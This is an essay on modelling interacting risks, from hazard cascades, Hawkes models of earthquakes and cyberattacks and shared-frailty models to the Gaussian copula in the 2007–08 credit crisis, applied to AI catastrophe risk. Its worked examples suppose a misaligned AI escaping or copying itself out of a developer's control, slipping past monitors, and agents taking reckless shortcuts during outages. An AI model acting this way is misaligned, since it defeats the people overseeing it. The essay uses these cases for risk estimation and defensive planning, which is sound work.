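Natural hazards also trigger one another. *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards*, a 2014 paper by Joel Gill and Bruce Malamud, maps these links for 21 hazards, including earthquakes, floods, wildfires and geomagnetic storms. Its grid has a row and a column for each hazard, and the literature supported an interaction in 90 of the 441 cells, about a fifth.

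Gill and Malamud (2016), in *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies*, extend this to human activity and technological failures, and distinguish three relationships. One event can trigger another, as when a storm causes a landslide. It can make another more likely without triggering it. Or it can strengthen or weaken a link between two others, as when deforestation makes a storm more likely to cause landslides. They also consider hazards that merely coincide. If volcanic ash has blocked the drains, a tropical storm may cause a worse flood.

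A similar grid for Bales's seven AI harms would have 49 cells, because the effect of cyberattacks on disinformation may differ from the effect of disinformation on cyberattacks. Filling it in would be an easy way to find interactions that nobody had thought of. A mark in a cell would show only that a link exists. Calculating a risk would also require the strength of the link, which experts estimate in cross-impact matrices.

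Gill and Malamud also report an argument by Marzocchi and colleagues that modelling interactions matters more over hours or days than over decades. A long record of tsunamis already includes those caused by earthquakes, so an estimate of the number of tsunamis in the next 50 years need not add them again. But a forecast for the hours after an earthquake has to include how much that earthquake raises the chance of a tsunami. There is no long record of AI catastrophes, so even long-range forecasts of AI risk have to model the interactions between risks.

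### Four types of compound event

*A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events* sorts these events into four types by how their parts combine. In a preconditioned event, earlier conditions make a hazard more damaging. In a multivariate event, several causes or hazards act together. In a temporally compounding event, hazards come in succession. In a spatially compounding event, hazards strike several connected places.

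*Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events* (Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues) studies one case of each type of compound event. Its example of the preconditioned type is the effect of spring weather on crops in a dry summer. The estimated chance of extremely poor growth is 10% after a normal spring but 30% after an exceptionally sunny one. Sunshine helps crops grow in spring but also dries out the soil, so an apparently good condition can make a later hazard worse.

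Their multivariate case is flooding in Perth, Australia, where a high sea level can keep a river from draining. They fit an equation for the water level that includes river flow multiplied by sea level, so the effect of each depends on the other. River flow tends to peak three or four days after a storm surge, so the two extremes rarely coincide now. But if the sea rose by half a metre, a river flood that now coincides with an ordinary tide would coincide with a sea level that is extreme by today's standards.

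They find an example of succession near Lisbon, where unusual clusters of rainy spells preceded 19 of 23 landslide events. They also find an example of connected places in France and Germany, where bad harvests are strongly correlated. This threatens Europe's food supply because one country is less able to make up for the other's losses.

AI combinations fit the same four types, and each type calls for different data.

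| Type | Possible AI example | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned | A hospital replaces most of its night staff with AI and runs well for years, then a cyberattack shuts the AI down | Harm from a shutdown with and without the staff cuts |
| Multivariate | Criminals attack a developer's network while a misaligned system tries to copy itself out | How often the two coincide, and the chance of escape when they do |
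| Successive | Three AI-assisted attacks hit one power company in a month | How long repairs take after each attack |
| Spatially compounding | A faulty update to one AI model halts ports in ten countries on the same day | How much these countries normally rely on one another's ports |

The types can overlap. For example, the faulty update would do more damage if the ports had already dismissed the people who used to do the work by hand. The table is most useful for showing which number is missing. An analyst who knew exactly how often attacks hit the power company would still misjudge the risk without knowing how long repairs take.

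### What a natech calculation for AI would need

A flood analyst starts with how often water reaches a certain height. Analysts have no comparable frequencies for AI's largest hazards, and capable AI agents have existed for far less time than the 40 years that Arkema wrongly relied on. Companies can count ordinary cyberattacks, but they may learn little from many small attacks about the rare one that disables many safeguards at once.

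AI also lacks fragility curves, partly because there is no agreed measure of intensity for the horizontal axis. SaferAI's cyberattack models come fairly close, since they estimate an attack's chance of success from the AI system's scores on hacking tests. A developer could also measure a curve for its own security team by running drills with 10, 100 and 1,000 alerts an hour, hiding a few simulated escape attempts among them, and recording how many the team misses at each level. This would show how quickly the team's performance falls in a crisis, the part of Bales's argument that most needs data.

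A harder problem is that human attackers respond to defences, whereas floods do not. Raising a generator by a metre doesn't change how often floodwater reaches two metres, so the analyst can estimate the frequency and the damage separately. But suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and 10% succeed. A new safeguard that halves the success rate should cut the number of successes from 10 to 5. If the attackers respond by trying twice as often, there will still be 10, and if half of them give up, there will be only 2.5. A misaligned AI system could adapt in the same way, so a fragility curve measured against last year's attacks may not hold for this year's.

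It is unclear whether anyone has applied the natech method to AI. Misuri and colleagues suggest extending their version to nuclear plants but do not mention AI. The method would suit hazards that have no target, such as power cuts and faulty updates.

Suppose AI agents working for a company attempt something dangerous on one day in 1,000, and a monitor misses 1% of these attempts. The company then has an undetected attempt about once every 270 years. Now suppose a day-long network failure happens once every five years. If the failure only switches off the monitor, it adds one undetected attempt every 5,000 years. If it leaves the monitor running but makes a dangerous attempt 100 times as likely that day, because the agents take reckless shortcuts to restore service, it also adds about one every 5,000 years. If it does both, it adds one every 50 years, about 50 times the sum of the two separate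 effects.

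## Aftershocks, cyberattacks and models in which one failure raises the rate of the next

A network failure that makes dangerous attempts 100 times as likely for a day temporarily raises the rate of those attempts. Models based on hazard rates can follow such changes through time. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, provided it hasn't occurred already. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, uses one to model a catastrophe. In its example, the rate stays at 1% a month for a year, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The chance of a catastrophe during that year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

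Earthquakes and cyberattacks do happen again. For events like these, the equivalent quantity is the current rate of events, given everything that has happened so far. In 1971 the statistician Alan Hawkes described a process in which each event raises that rate for a while. According to *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024), it became popular only in the last 20 years, possibly because of its uses in finance. In its simplest form:

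λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

The rate at time t is a background rate μ plus a contribution from each earlier event. Here tᵢ is the time of an earlier event, and φ is how much that event still adds to the rate, given the time elapsed since tᵢ.

The most useful number in such a model is the branching ratio n, the average number of events that each event directly triggers. If n is 0.5, a background event directly triggers 0.5 events on average, those trigger another 0.25, and so on, for a total of one additional event. Half of all events are therefore background events, and earlier events triggered the other half. Whenever n is below one, it equals the share of events that earlier ones triggered. If n is above one, the chain can grow without limit.

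### Aftershocks

Seismologists use a version called the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Seismicity Criticality*, write it as:

λ(t, x, y) = μ(x, y) + Σ F(mᵢ) T(t − tᵢ) S(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ, mᵢ)

The rate of earthquakes at a given time and place is the background rate there, which comes from the movement of tectonic plates, plus a contribution from every earlier earthquake. Each contribution grows exponentially with that earthquake's magnitude (F) and shrinks with the time since it (T) and the distance from it (S).

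Li and colleagues fitted the model to earthquakes in California since 1985, New Zealand since 1990, and the Chinese provinces of Sichuan and Yunnan since 2000, with records back to 1970 to help identify triggers. They estimate that earlier earthquakes triggered 71–74% of the earthquakes in California, 75–77% in New Zealand and 79–84% in the Chinese provinces. *Prediction* (2010) gave a range of 60% to 99%.

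The estimated share of earthquakes triggered by earlier ones depends heavily on what the model leaves out. If the data omit small earthquakes or those just outside the region, some triggers are missing and the estimate is too low. If the model uses the same background rate everywhere, the estimate is close to 100%, because triggering is then the only way to explain why earthquakes cluster where they do. Li and colleagues describe the same mistake in finance. Trading is busiest at the start and end of the day, and a model with a constant background rate attributes this daily pattern to trades triggering other trades.

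ETAS forecasts well once an earthquake sequence has begun. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) finds that it does far better than a model with constant rates, with the largest gains on the most active days. But on the day of the magnitude-7.3 Landers earthquake in 1992, the ETAS forecast was slightly worse than the constant-rate forecast, presumably because little had happened beforehand to raise the rate.

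Italy has run a real-time system since 2013 that combines ETAS with similar models. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) tested its weekly forecasts for small cells of the country against 172 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more. An alarm for the 24% of combinations of cell and week with the highest forecasts would have covered 95% of those in which an earthquake struck. But that alarm would sound whenever the weekly probability exceeded 0.0028%, and there would be more than 4,000 false alarms for each correct one. Some of the success comes from knowing where earthquakes usually happen, which doesn't require a model of triggering. The forecasts were too low after the strongest shocks, when the records miss many aftershocks.

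The worst weeks are harder to forecast. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) tested weekly forecasts for the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. Of 2,448 combinations of area and week, six had at least three earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more. A version of ETAS that treated earthquakes within a week as independent gave an expected count of only 0.72 such combinations. Simulating chains of aftershocks within the week removed this shortfall but overestimated the total number of earthquakes by about a quarter. A model of AI failures that updated its rates once a year would also underestimate clusters if one failure could lead to the next within days.

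### Cyberattacks

Insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, so contagious cyberattacks are a problem for them. Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet (2020), in *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance*, fitted a Hawkes model to US data breaches that allowed breaches of one type to raise the rate of another. The model fitted the data better when the effect of a breach took time to build up.

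Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, added a second reason for attacks to cluster: the publication of software vulnerabilities that many attackers can exploit. With slightly simplified symbols, their model is:

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ a e^(−δ(t − vₖ)) + Σ m e^(−δ(t − tᵢ))

The rate of attacks has a background level λ₀. Each vulnerability published at time vₖ raises the rate by *a*, each attack at time tᵢ raises it by *m*, and both effects decay at rate δ. The branching ratio is *m*/δ.

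The attack data come from Hackmageddon, a public database of significant attacks that Paolo Passeri compiles using his own judgement. It lists 2,528 attacks for 2021, the year Boumezoued and colleagues used to fit the model. As the researchers included more vulnerabilities, the estimated share of attacks triggered by earlier attacks fell.

| Vulnerabilities in the model | Share triggered by earlier attacks |
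|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Those linked to attacks in Hackmageddon | 58% |
| All those that attackers are known to have exploited | 56% |
| All published ones with a severity above 5 out of 10 | 36% |

In the last version, as fitted, about 29% of attacks come directly from vulnerabilities and 35% from the background. Boumezoued and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which the true branching ratio was 0.71. Leaving out the external events raised the estimate to 1.04, which would imply an outbreak that could grow without limit.

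Even the 36% may not all be contagion, because attackers may be more active on some days than on others. The fitted effect of an attack halves in about nine hours, but the database gives only the date of each attack, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

Boumezoued and colleagues then used the model to forecast 2022. The fitted rates imply about 2,540 attacks, 4% below the 2,649 that the database lists, but repeating the previous year's count would have been almost as accurate. The spread of the forecast is more informative. Triggering multiplies the variance of the yearly count by about 1/(1 − n)², where n is the branching ratio. If attacks were independent, 95% of years would fall within about 100 attacks of the average, and 2022 would be just outside that range. With a branching ratio of 0.36, the range is about 150 either way, which includes 2022. With 0.61, it is about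 250. An insurer that used 0.61 when the true ratio was 0.36 would hold larger reserves than it needed.

In both the earthquake model and the cyberattack model, the contributions of earlier events to the rate add. Two attacks yesterday raise the expected number of attacks today by the sum of what each would have added alone, so the interaction contrast is zero. But triggering makes bad days more common, and the harm on those days can be superadditive because the capacity to respond is limited, as Bales describes. For example, the insurer that Boumezoued and colleagues consider can help only five victims a day.

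### Two failures over ten years

When catastrophe requires particular failures to coincide, a multi-state model is more useful. It lists the possible conditions of a system and the rate of moving from each to the next. In an invented example, catastrophe requires both that an AI system escapes its developer's control and that the agency that would contain it breaks down. Each failure occurs at a rate of 2% a year while the other has not happened. An escaped system might attack the agency, and a weak agency might let developers become careless, so either failure raises the rate of the other fivefold, to 10% a year.

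```
                 4% a year                10% a year
Neither failure ----------> One failure ------------> Both: catastrophe
       ^                         |
       |        recovery         |
       +-------------------------+
```

The first step has a rate of 4% because either failure can come first. Without recovery, the probability of catastrophe within T years is:

P = 1 − [b e^(−aT) − a e^(−bT)] / (b − a)

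Here a is the rate of the first step and b is the rate of the second. With a = 0.04 and b = 0.10, the probability that both failures happen within ten years is 12.8%. If the failures are independent, b is 0.02 and the probability is 3.3%, which matches the square of each failure's 18.1% chance of happening in that time.

The fivefold increase also raises each failure's ten-year probability from 18.1% to 22.9%. An analyst who knew this probability exactly but assumed the failures were independent would square it and estimate a 5.2% chance of both, less than half the true figure.

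Recovery returns the system to its first state, so catastrophe now requires both failures to be present at once. If r is the recovery rate, the same formula works after replacing a and b with the two solutions of x² − (a + b + r)x + ab = 0.

| Average time to recover from the first failure | Ten-year risk if independent | Ten-year risk if each raises the other's rate fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 3.3% | 12.8% |
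| Five years | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| One year | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| One month | 0.07% | 0.3% |

Recovering within a year on average lowers the risk about as much as making the failures independent would. Recovering that quickly may be easier to achieve, since a government can practise rebuilding an agency without knowing why the two failures are linked. But the calculation assumes that recovery is always possible, and an AI system that had copied itself widely might be impossible to recapture.

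### Contagion or a shared hidden condition

Failures can also cluster without causing one another if a hidden condition raises the rates of several at once. Statisticians call this shared frailty. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the developer and the agency both rely on software with the same undiscovered flaw. Each failure occurs at a rate of 12.2% a year with the flaw and 0.73% a year without it, and neither failure affects the other.

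Over ten years, each failure then has a 22.9% chance, and the chance of both is 12.8%, exactly as in the contagion example. Watching events would not help much in telling the two explanations apart. If one failure happened early, an observer should conclude that the flaw was probably present and raise the estimated rate of the other to about 10.5% a year, compared with 10% under contagion. But the two explanations call for different policies.

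| Policy | Ten-year risk under contagion | Ten-year risk under shared frailty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Prevent each failure from affecting the other | 3.3% | 12.8% |
| Find and remove the shared flaw | 12.8% | 0.5% |

Research on corporate defaults has dealt with this problem for decades. *Model risk on credit risk* (2015) describes contagion as a direct link between companies, such as a supply chain, and frailty as the "Enron effect". When the public learned of Enron's disputed accounting, estimates of default risk changed for many companies that probably had no direct links to it. A government can limit contagion by rescuing a car maker, which protects its suppliers. Under frailty, better audits would be more useful, because rescuing one company with misleading accounts does nothing for the next. Copulas, which banks used to price bundles of loans, describe how often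 defaults coincide but not whether contagion or frailty is the cause.

In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues estimated US companies' default rates from observable factors and tested whether defaults from 1979 to 2004 clustered more than those rates implied. The defaults did cluster more, which could reflect contagion, frailty or a mistake in the estimated rates. In *Correlation in corporate defaults*, Lando and Nielsen (2010) used almost the same defaults but a different equation for the rates, and the excess clustering was no longer significant. They argue that the earlier test mainly detects badly specified rates. Kramer and Löffler, in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, also estimated the rates differently and reached a similar conclusion.

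Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, allowed for observed factors, hidden factors and contagion. They rejected the hypothesis that shared factors alone explain the clustering, and found strong evidence of contagion. In principle, researchers can use timing to tell contagion from hidden factors. Under contagion, a default should immediately raise other companies' default rates, whereas a hidden factor such as the state of the economy rises and falls whether or not a particular company defaults. This takes data on many companies over many years, because a single pair of failures provides almost nothing to compare.

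Another way to test for contagion is to look for the damage it should do. Lando and Nielsen (2008) examined what happened to other companies after a default. Their credit ratings fell, but that might reflect how rating agencies behave. The default had no effect on the other companies' quick ratios, which compare liquid assets with short-term debts, but it had some effect on their distance to default, which measures how far a company's value is above what it owes. For AI, the equivalent would be to check whether an incident at one developer weakened security at another, not only whether the second developer also had an incident.

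The best evidence would come from preventing one failure and seeing what happens to the other. In the ten-year example, preventing the escape would lower the agency's chance of breaking down from 22.9% to 18.1% under contagion, but would not change it under frailty. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 1,100 cases with a safeguard against escape and 1,100 without it, each observed for ten years. That is feasible for companies or computer networks, but not for national agencies.

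Boumezoued and colleagues simulated a ten-day outbreak using the version of the cyberattack model with a branching ratio of 0.36. Lowering the background rate, for example by training staff, reduced the number of attacks considerably. Making attacks less contagious, for example by patching systems faster, had little effect. They note that reducing contagion may also cost more, since it can require companies to disconnect computers and interrupt their business. An insurer that relied on the 61% estimate might therefore spend too much on containing attacks and too little on preventing them.

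### Hazard models built for AI

Several papers from late 2026 apply hazard rates to AI. Besides *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, they include *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). All four divide the hazard into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having AI systems of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. In symbols:

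λ = e^(−S) × [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress]

F is the capability of the most advanced AI, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of progress, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Pausing development stops the step hazard. The state hazard continues, but falls as safety research adds to S.

The models' numbers come from judgement. Their starting point, a 75% probability of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff, is taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The takeoff is the period of rapid progress that ends with AI better than top human experts. The 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which the models split equally between state and step hazard, and they place three quarters of it in the second half of capability development. A year of safety research multiplies later hazard by 0.36, a value that *Safety Research and the Allocation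 of Frontier Compute* fits to another judgement about risk. An extra year of research before the takeoff would lower the 75% to about 39%, ignoring any risk during that year. Because the four papers share these assumptions, their agreement is not independent evidence for the numbers.

None of the four models includes a second failure that changes the hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* define the catastrophe as a single, irreversible loss of human control. A modeller could add a state for a war or a wave of cyberattacks and raise the hazard while that state lasts. They would then also have to estimate how often the crisis begins, how long it lasts, and how much it multiplies the hazard.

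The results would also depend on the starting probability of catastrophe. Suppose a war and a wave of cyberattacks would each double the hazard throughout the takeoff and together would quadruple it. Starting from 75%, either one raises the probability to 93.8%, and both raise it to 99.6%. The interaction contrast is about −13 percentage points, so the two crises are subadditive, because little room is left below 100%. Starting from 2%, either one raises the probability to 4.0%, and both raise it to 7.8%. The contrast is then about +1.8 points, which makes the same crises superadditive.

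## The Gaussian copula and the credit losses of 2007 and 2008

Someone estimating AI risk may have a probability for each route and a rough idea of how closely the routes are linked, but no record of when one failure follows another. Banks had a similar problem in the late 1990s. They could estimate the chance that each borrower would default, but they also needed the chance that many would default together. They adopted the Gaussian copula, a model that became notorious when credit markets collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

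### Joining separate default risks

David Li, the statistician who brought copulas into credit modelling, had trained in actuarial science and saw that a company's default resembled a death. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace his idea to work on pensions for married couples. Insurers usually priced these pensions as if spouses died independently, although the death of one can raise the other's chance of dying. Three actuaries used a copula to allow for this "broken heart" effect and found that doing so cut the value of a joint pension by about 5%.

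In *On Default Correlation* (2000), Li starts with the time until each borrower defaults. Bond prices give a probability distribution for each borrower separately, but these marginal distributions don't determine how often two borrowers default together. As Li puts it, the problem "has no unique solution", so the modeller has to choose one. Haugh (2016), in *An Introduction to Copulas*, gives the theorem that makes the choice explicit:

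F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

F₁ to Fₙ are the separate distributions, F is the joint distribution, and C is the copula. Each separate distribution converts a value into a percentile, and the copula describes only how the percentiles are related. Suppose two borrowers each have a 2% chance of defaulting within five years. If their defaults are independent, the copula multiplies the two percentiles, and the chance that both default is 0.04%. If they always default together, the copula takes the smaller percentile, and the chance that both default is 2%.

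The Gaussian copula covers the range between these cases with a correlation ρ. In its simplest form, each borrower gets a score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is a random number shared by all the borrowers, which can be thought of as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is a random number for borrower i alone. All of these numbers are drawn from the normal distribution, or bell curve. A borrower defaults if its score falls below a cut-off, which the modeller sets to match that borrower's individual chance of default. The correlation between any two scores is ρ.

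This structure predates Li's work. Oldrich Vasicek had built an equivalent model between 1987 and 1991, and J.P. Morgan had been selling a similar system since 1997. Their models covered a single period, whereas Li's also modelled the timing of each default. With almost no data on how companies' fortunes moved together, Vasicek used the normal distribution because it was the most familiar choice.

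### How one correlation set the price of the safest slice

The model's most important use was for collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank puts many loans or bonds into a pool and sells investors slices of the income. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes a typical division, in which the equity slice covers 5% of the pool and takes the first losses, the mezzanine slice covers the next 15%, and the senior slice covers the remaining 80%. Investors in the senior slice lose nothing until losses exceed 20% of the pool, so that slice could earn the top rating, AAA, even if the average loan in the pool was rated much lower.

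The safety of the senior slice depends on the correlation. Suppose the pool contains very many equal loans, each with a 2% chance of defaulting over five years, and lenders recover nothing from a default. The Gaussian copula then gives these results.

| Correlation | Chance that fewer than 0.5% of loans default | Chance that the senior slice loses money | Average loss on the senior slice |
|---|---|---|---|
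| 0.01 | Almost zero | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.004% | 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

On average, 2% of the loans default in every row. A higher correlation makes very good and very bad outcomes more common, which moves losses from the equity slice to the senior one. A fair price for the senior slice has to compensate investors for its average loss, and raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies that loss by several hundred.

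If the model were right, one correlation would explain the prices of all the slices of a pool. In a companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears report that traders always had to assume a higher correlation for the safest slice than for the mezzanine ones. On some days during the crisis, no correlation could reproduce the price of insuring the safest slices against loss. Modellers had been assuming that lenders would always recover 40% of what a defaulting company owed. They got the model working again on most days by assuming instead that lenders recover less when the economy is bad.

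### What the ratings assumed and what investors lost

The largest losses came from CDOs that contained slices of other pools. Banks pooled subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, and divided each pool into slices. They then combined mezzanine slices, often rated only BBB, from many pools into a new CDO that had a large AAA slice of its own.

The rating agencies assessed these products in two steps, with one group rating the mortgage slices and another rating the CDO. When Standard & Poor's introduced its Gaussian model in 2001, it had little data on how mortgage slices moved together. It used a correlation of 0.3 for slices backed by the same type of loan, as it did for companies in the same industry.

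That figure was probably much too low. A large pool of mortgages averages out the misfortunes of individual households, so the remaining risk is mostly that house prices fall across the country. A fall deep enough to cause losses in the mezzanine slice of one pool would cause losses in the same slice of most others. Pooling these slices therefore removes little further risk.

Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion, according to figures that MacKenzie and Spears cite. These totals don't show what share of the AAA slices failed, but losses of $115 billion at four companies are hard to reconcile with products that agencies had mostly rated very safe.

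We also can't tell from the losses how much of the error came from the correlation, because the agencies underestimated the separate default risks too. Subprime securities dated only from the 1990s, and their records covered a period of rising house prices and one mild recession. Both errors would make the average loss on the senior slice in the example above higher than predicted.

| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
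|---|---|---|
| Each loan has a 2% chance of default | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| Each loan has a 10% chance of default | 2.1% | 4.7% |

With these made-up figures, getting the default risk wrong does more damage than getting the correlation wrong. The two errors are also superadditive, with an interaction contrast of about 2.2 percentage points, so nearly half of the 4.7% arises only because the modeller made both mistakes.

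### Tail dependence

Another criticism is that the Gaussian copula has the wrong shape, whatever correlation one puts into it. The criticism concerns tail dependence, which for low values such as a fall in a company's assets is:

λ = lim (q → 0) P(X₂ ≤ F₂⁻¹(q) | X₁ ≤ F₁⁻¹(q))

Here F₁⁻¹(q) is the level that X₁ falls below with probability q. One first considers the probability that the second quantity is in its worst 5% given that the first is in its own worst 5%, then does the same for the worst 1%, and so on as the percentage shrinks towards zero. For losses, the worst values are the highest ones, so the definition uses the upper tail instead.

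Under a Gaussian copula the limit is zero for any correlation between −1 and 1. The Student t copula behaves differently. It takes the same correlated normal variables and divides them all by one shared random number. When that number happens to be small, all the variables become extreme together. A second parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, controls how often this happens, and the t copula approaches the Gaussian one as ν grows. Its tail dependence is:

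λ = 2 × t₍ν₊₁₎(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)])

where t₍ν₊₁₎ is the cumulative Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, λ is about 0.25. The two copulas then give these chances that the second quantity is extreme, given that the first is.

| How extreme | Gaussian copula | Student t copula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 13% | 29% |
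| Worst 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

Both columns have the same correlation. The t copula makes two events moderately more likely to happen together than the Gaussian copula does when each has a one-in-20 chance, and about five times as likely when each has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Researchers had evidence against the Gaussian copula before the crisis. In *Extreme events and multi-name credit derivatives*, Mashal, Naldi and Zeevi (2003) fitted t copulas to nearly two years of daily data on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. The best fit had 12 or 13 degrees of freedom, and they rejected the Gaussian copula with near certainty. Two of the three worked at Lehman Brothers, which failed in 2008. The departure from the Gaussian copula was modest, since tail dependence is only about 0.06 with 12 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5. Daily movements in large companies'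 values may also be weak evidence about mortgages.

Tail dependence between pairs can also mislead when the pool is large. *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* (Cooke, Kousky and Joe, 2010) compares three copulas in a model of two groups of events. Each event has a 10% chance of happening and a rank correlation of 0.5 with a hidden variable that affects them all. The table gives the chance that more than 70% of the events in the second group happen, given that more than 70% of those in the first group do.

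| Copula | Two groups of 10 | Two groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, which has upper tail dependence | 60% | 84% |
| Gaussian | 26% | 90% |
| Frank, which has none | 14% | 0.1% |

The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence between pairs, yet with groups of 100 it links the two disasters more tightly than the Gumbel copula does. With so many events, a disaster in one group is nearly conclusive evidence that the hidden variable is extreme, and the other group depends on the same variable. The two copulas differ mainly in how often the first disaster happens, which in very large groups is about 1.4% of the time under the Gumbel copula and 0.04% under the Gaussian. A modeller should therefore check the probability of the whole disaster as well as the strength of the link between its parts.

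### Whether the formula was to blame

*Recipe for Disaster* (2009), a magazine article by the journalist Felix Salmon, is the best-known account of the crisis and calls Li's model "the formula that killed Wall Street". Salmon argues that the model let banks create and sell huge quantities of new securities, and made so much money that people largely ignored warnings about its limits.

Donnelly and Embrechts reply that mathematics did not cause the crisis, and that a misuse of it was at worst one contributor. They call the model too simple for what banks used it for, but they reject the idea that few people had noticed. Embrechts had co-written a report on the pitfalls of correlation in 1998, and after Embrechts presented it the following year, Li came up to him in a coffee break. The trade magazine Risk published an article on the model's blind spot in October 2001, according to its retrospective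 *Risk 25*.

They put more weight on incentives. Banks that sold their mortgages had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. The banks were supposed to keep the riskiest slice, but some did not, and lending standards fell. Rating agencies advised banks on designing securities and then rated those same securities.

Criticism of the Gaussian copula came up even in MacKenzie and Spears's early interviews, although they had not set out to study what people thought of the model. They and a colleague interviewed 114 people in the industry, including eight modellers they spoke to before the crisis. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the model, and four of those were critical, including three who had helped to develop it. The sample is small, but hindsight about the crash can't explain the answers.

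Banks kept the model because everybody else used it. A trader who agreed a ten-year deal wanted to record the expected profit on the first day, since bonuses depended on it. Accountants accepted the figure if it came from the standard model and was close to what other banks reported. Even J.P. Morgan, whose staff had developed the standard version, adopted it internally only after its competitors had. A modeller with a better formula would have had to hedge against prices that others set with the worse one, and might have lost money for years.

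The trading desks that used the model in this way lost perhaps a billion dollars each, which a large bank can survive. The ruinous losses came through the ratings, because people could choose pools of assets to suit the published model. Two interviewees used optimisation software to find the highest-yielding pools that still qualified for a large AAA slice. Investors demand higher yields for assets they consider riskier, so the software was in effect searching for risks that the model missed. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that ratings based on modest correlations helped cause very highly correlated defaults.

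These replies make a convincing case that the formula was not enough to cause the crisis. A t copula would have relied on the same short record of defaults, and banks could have searched it for weaknesses in the same way. But the replies don't fully clear the formula, because an assumption of modest correlation turned BBB slices into AAA ones. Salmon and his critics agree on more than the headline suggests, since both say that experts had given warnings. They differ mainly on whether to blame the model or the people who went on using it.

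### Small correlations in flood insurance

Even an accurate correlation can be dangerous if it is small enough to ignore. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, calls such figures micro-correlations. If every pair of policies has the same correlation ρ and every policy is equally variable, the correlation between the total claims of two separate groups of N policies is:

Nρ / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

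With a correlation of 0.01 and groups of 100, this is 1 / 1.99, or about 0.50. Adding policies together averages out the risk particular to each one but leaves the risk they share.

Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, find this pattern in US flood insurance claims from 1980 to 2006, adjusted for local income growth. The correlation between two randomly chosen counties averaged 0.04, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 91% of pairs. The average rose to 0.23 between two groups of 100 counties and 0.71 between two groups of 500. The formula predicts 0.81 for groups of 100. The observed figure is probably lower because a few counties with enormous claims dominate the totals, which breaks the assumption that all counties are equally variable.

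They then work out what an insurer would have to charge. The insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim, and wants at most a 0.5% chance of running out of money.

| Correlation between policies | Premium as a multiple of the expected claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 3.58 |

No homeowner in their model would find insurance worth buying at 3.58 times the expected claim. The true multiple could be even higher, because they assume that total claims follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.01, the average number of claims is 100 and the standard deviation is also about 100, so a normal distribution implies a 16% chance of a negative number of claims. An exponential distribution with the same average and standard deviation would give a multiple of 5.3. An insurer that knew the correlation exactly could therefore still charge far too little.

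Flood claims can also have tail dependence. In the United States, ordinary home insurance covers wind damage and a federal programme covers flooding. The two kinds of damage are often unrelated, since a river can rise in calm weather, but a severe hurricane causes both. In Florida between 2002 and 2006, the counties and months with the highest wind claims also tended to have the highest flood claims.

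### Estimating joint extremes in AI

An insurer covering companies that use AI agents could face the same problem. Most incidents would be local, such as an agent deleting one company's files, so losses at any two companies would look almost uncorrelated. But many companies rely on the same few models, and a fault in one model could affect thousands of customers on the same day.

Detecting a correlation of 0.01 between two companies would take nearly 80,000 weekly observations by the usual statistical standards. But if every pair has that correlation, the totals for two groups of 100 companies have a correlation of about 0.5, which takes only about 30 weeks to detect. Anyone collecting data on AI incidents should therefore compare group totals before concluding that failures are independent.

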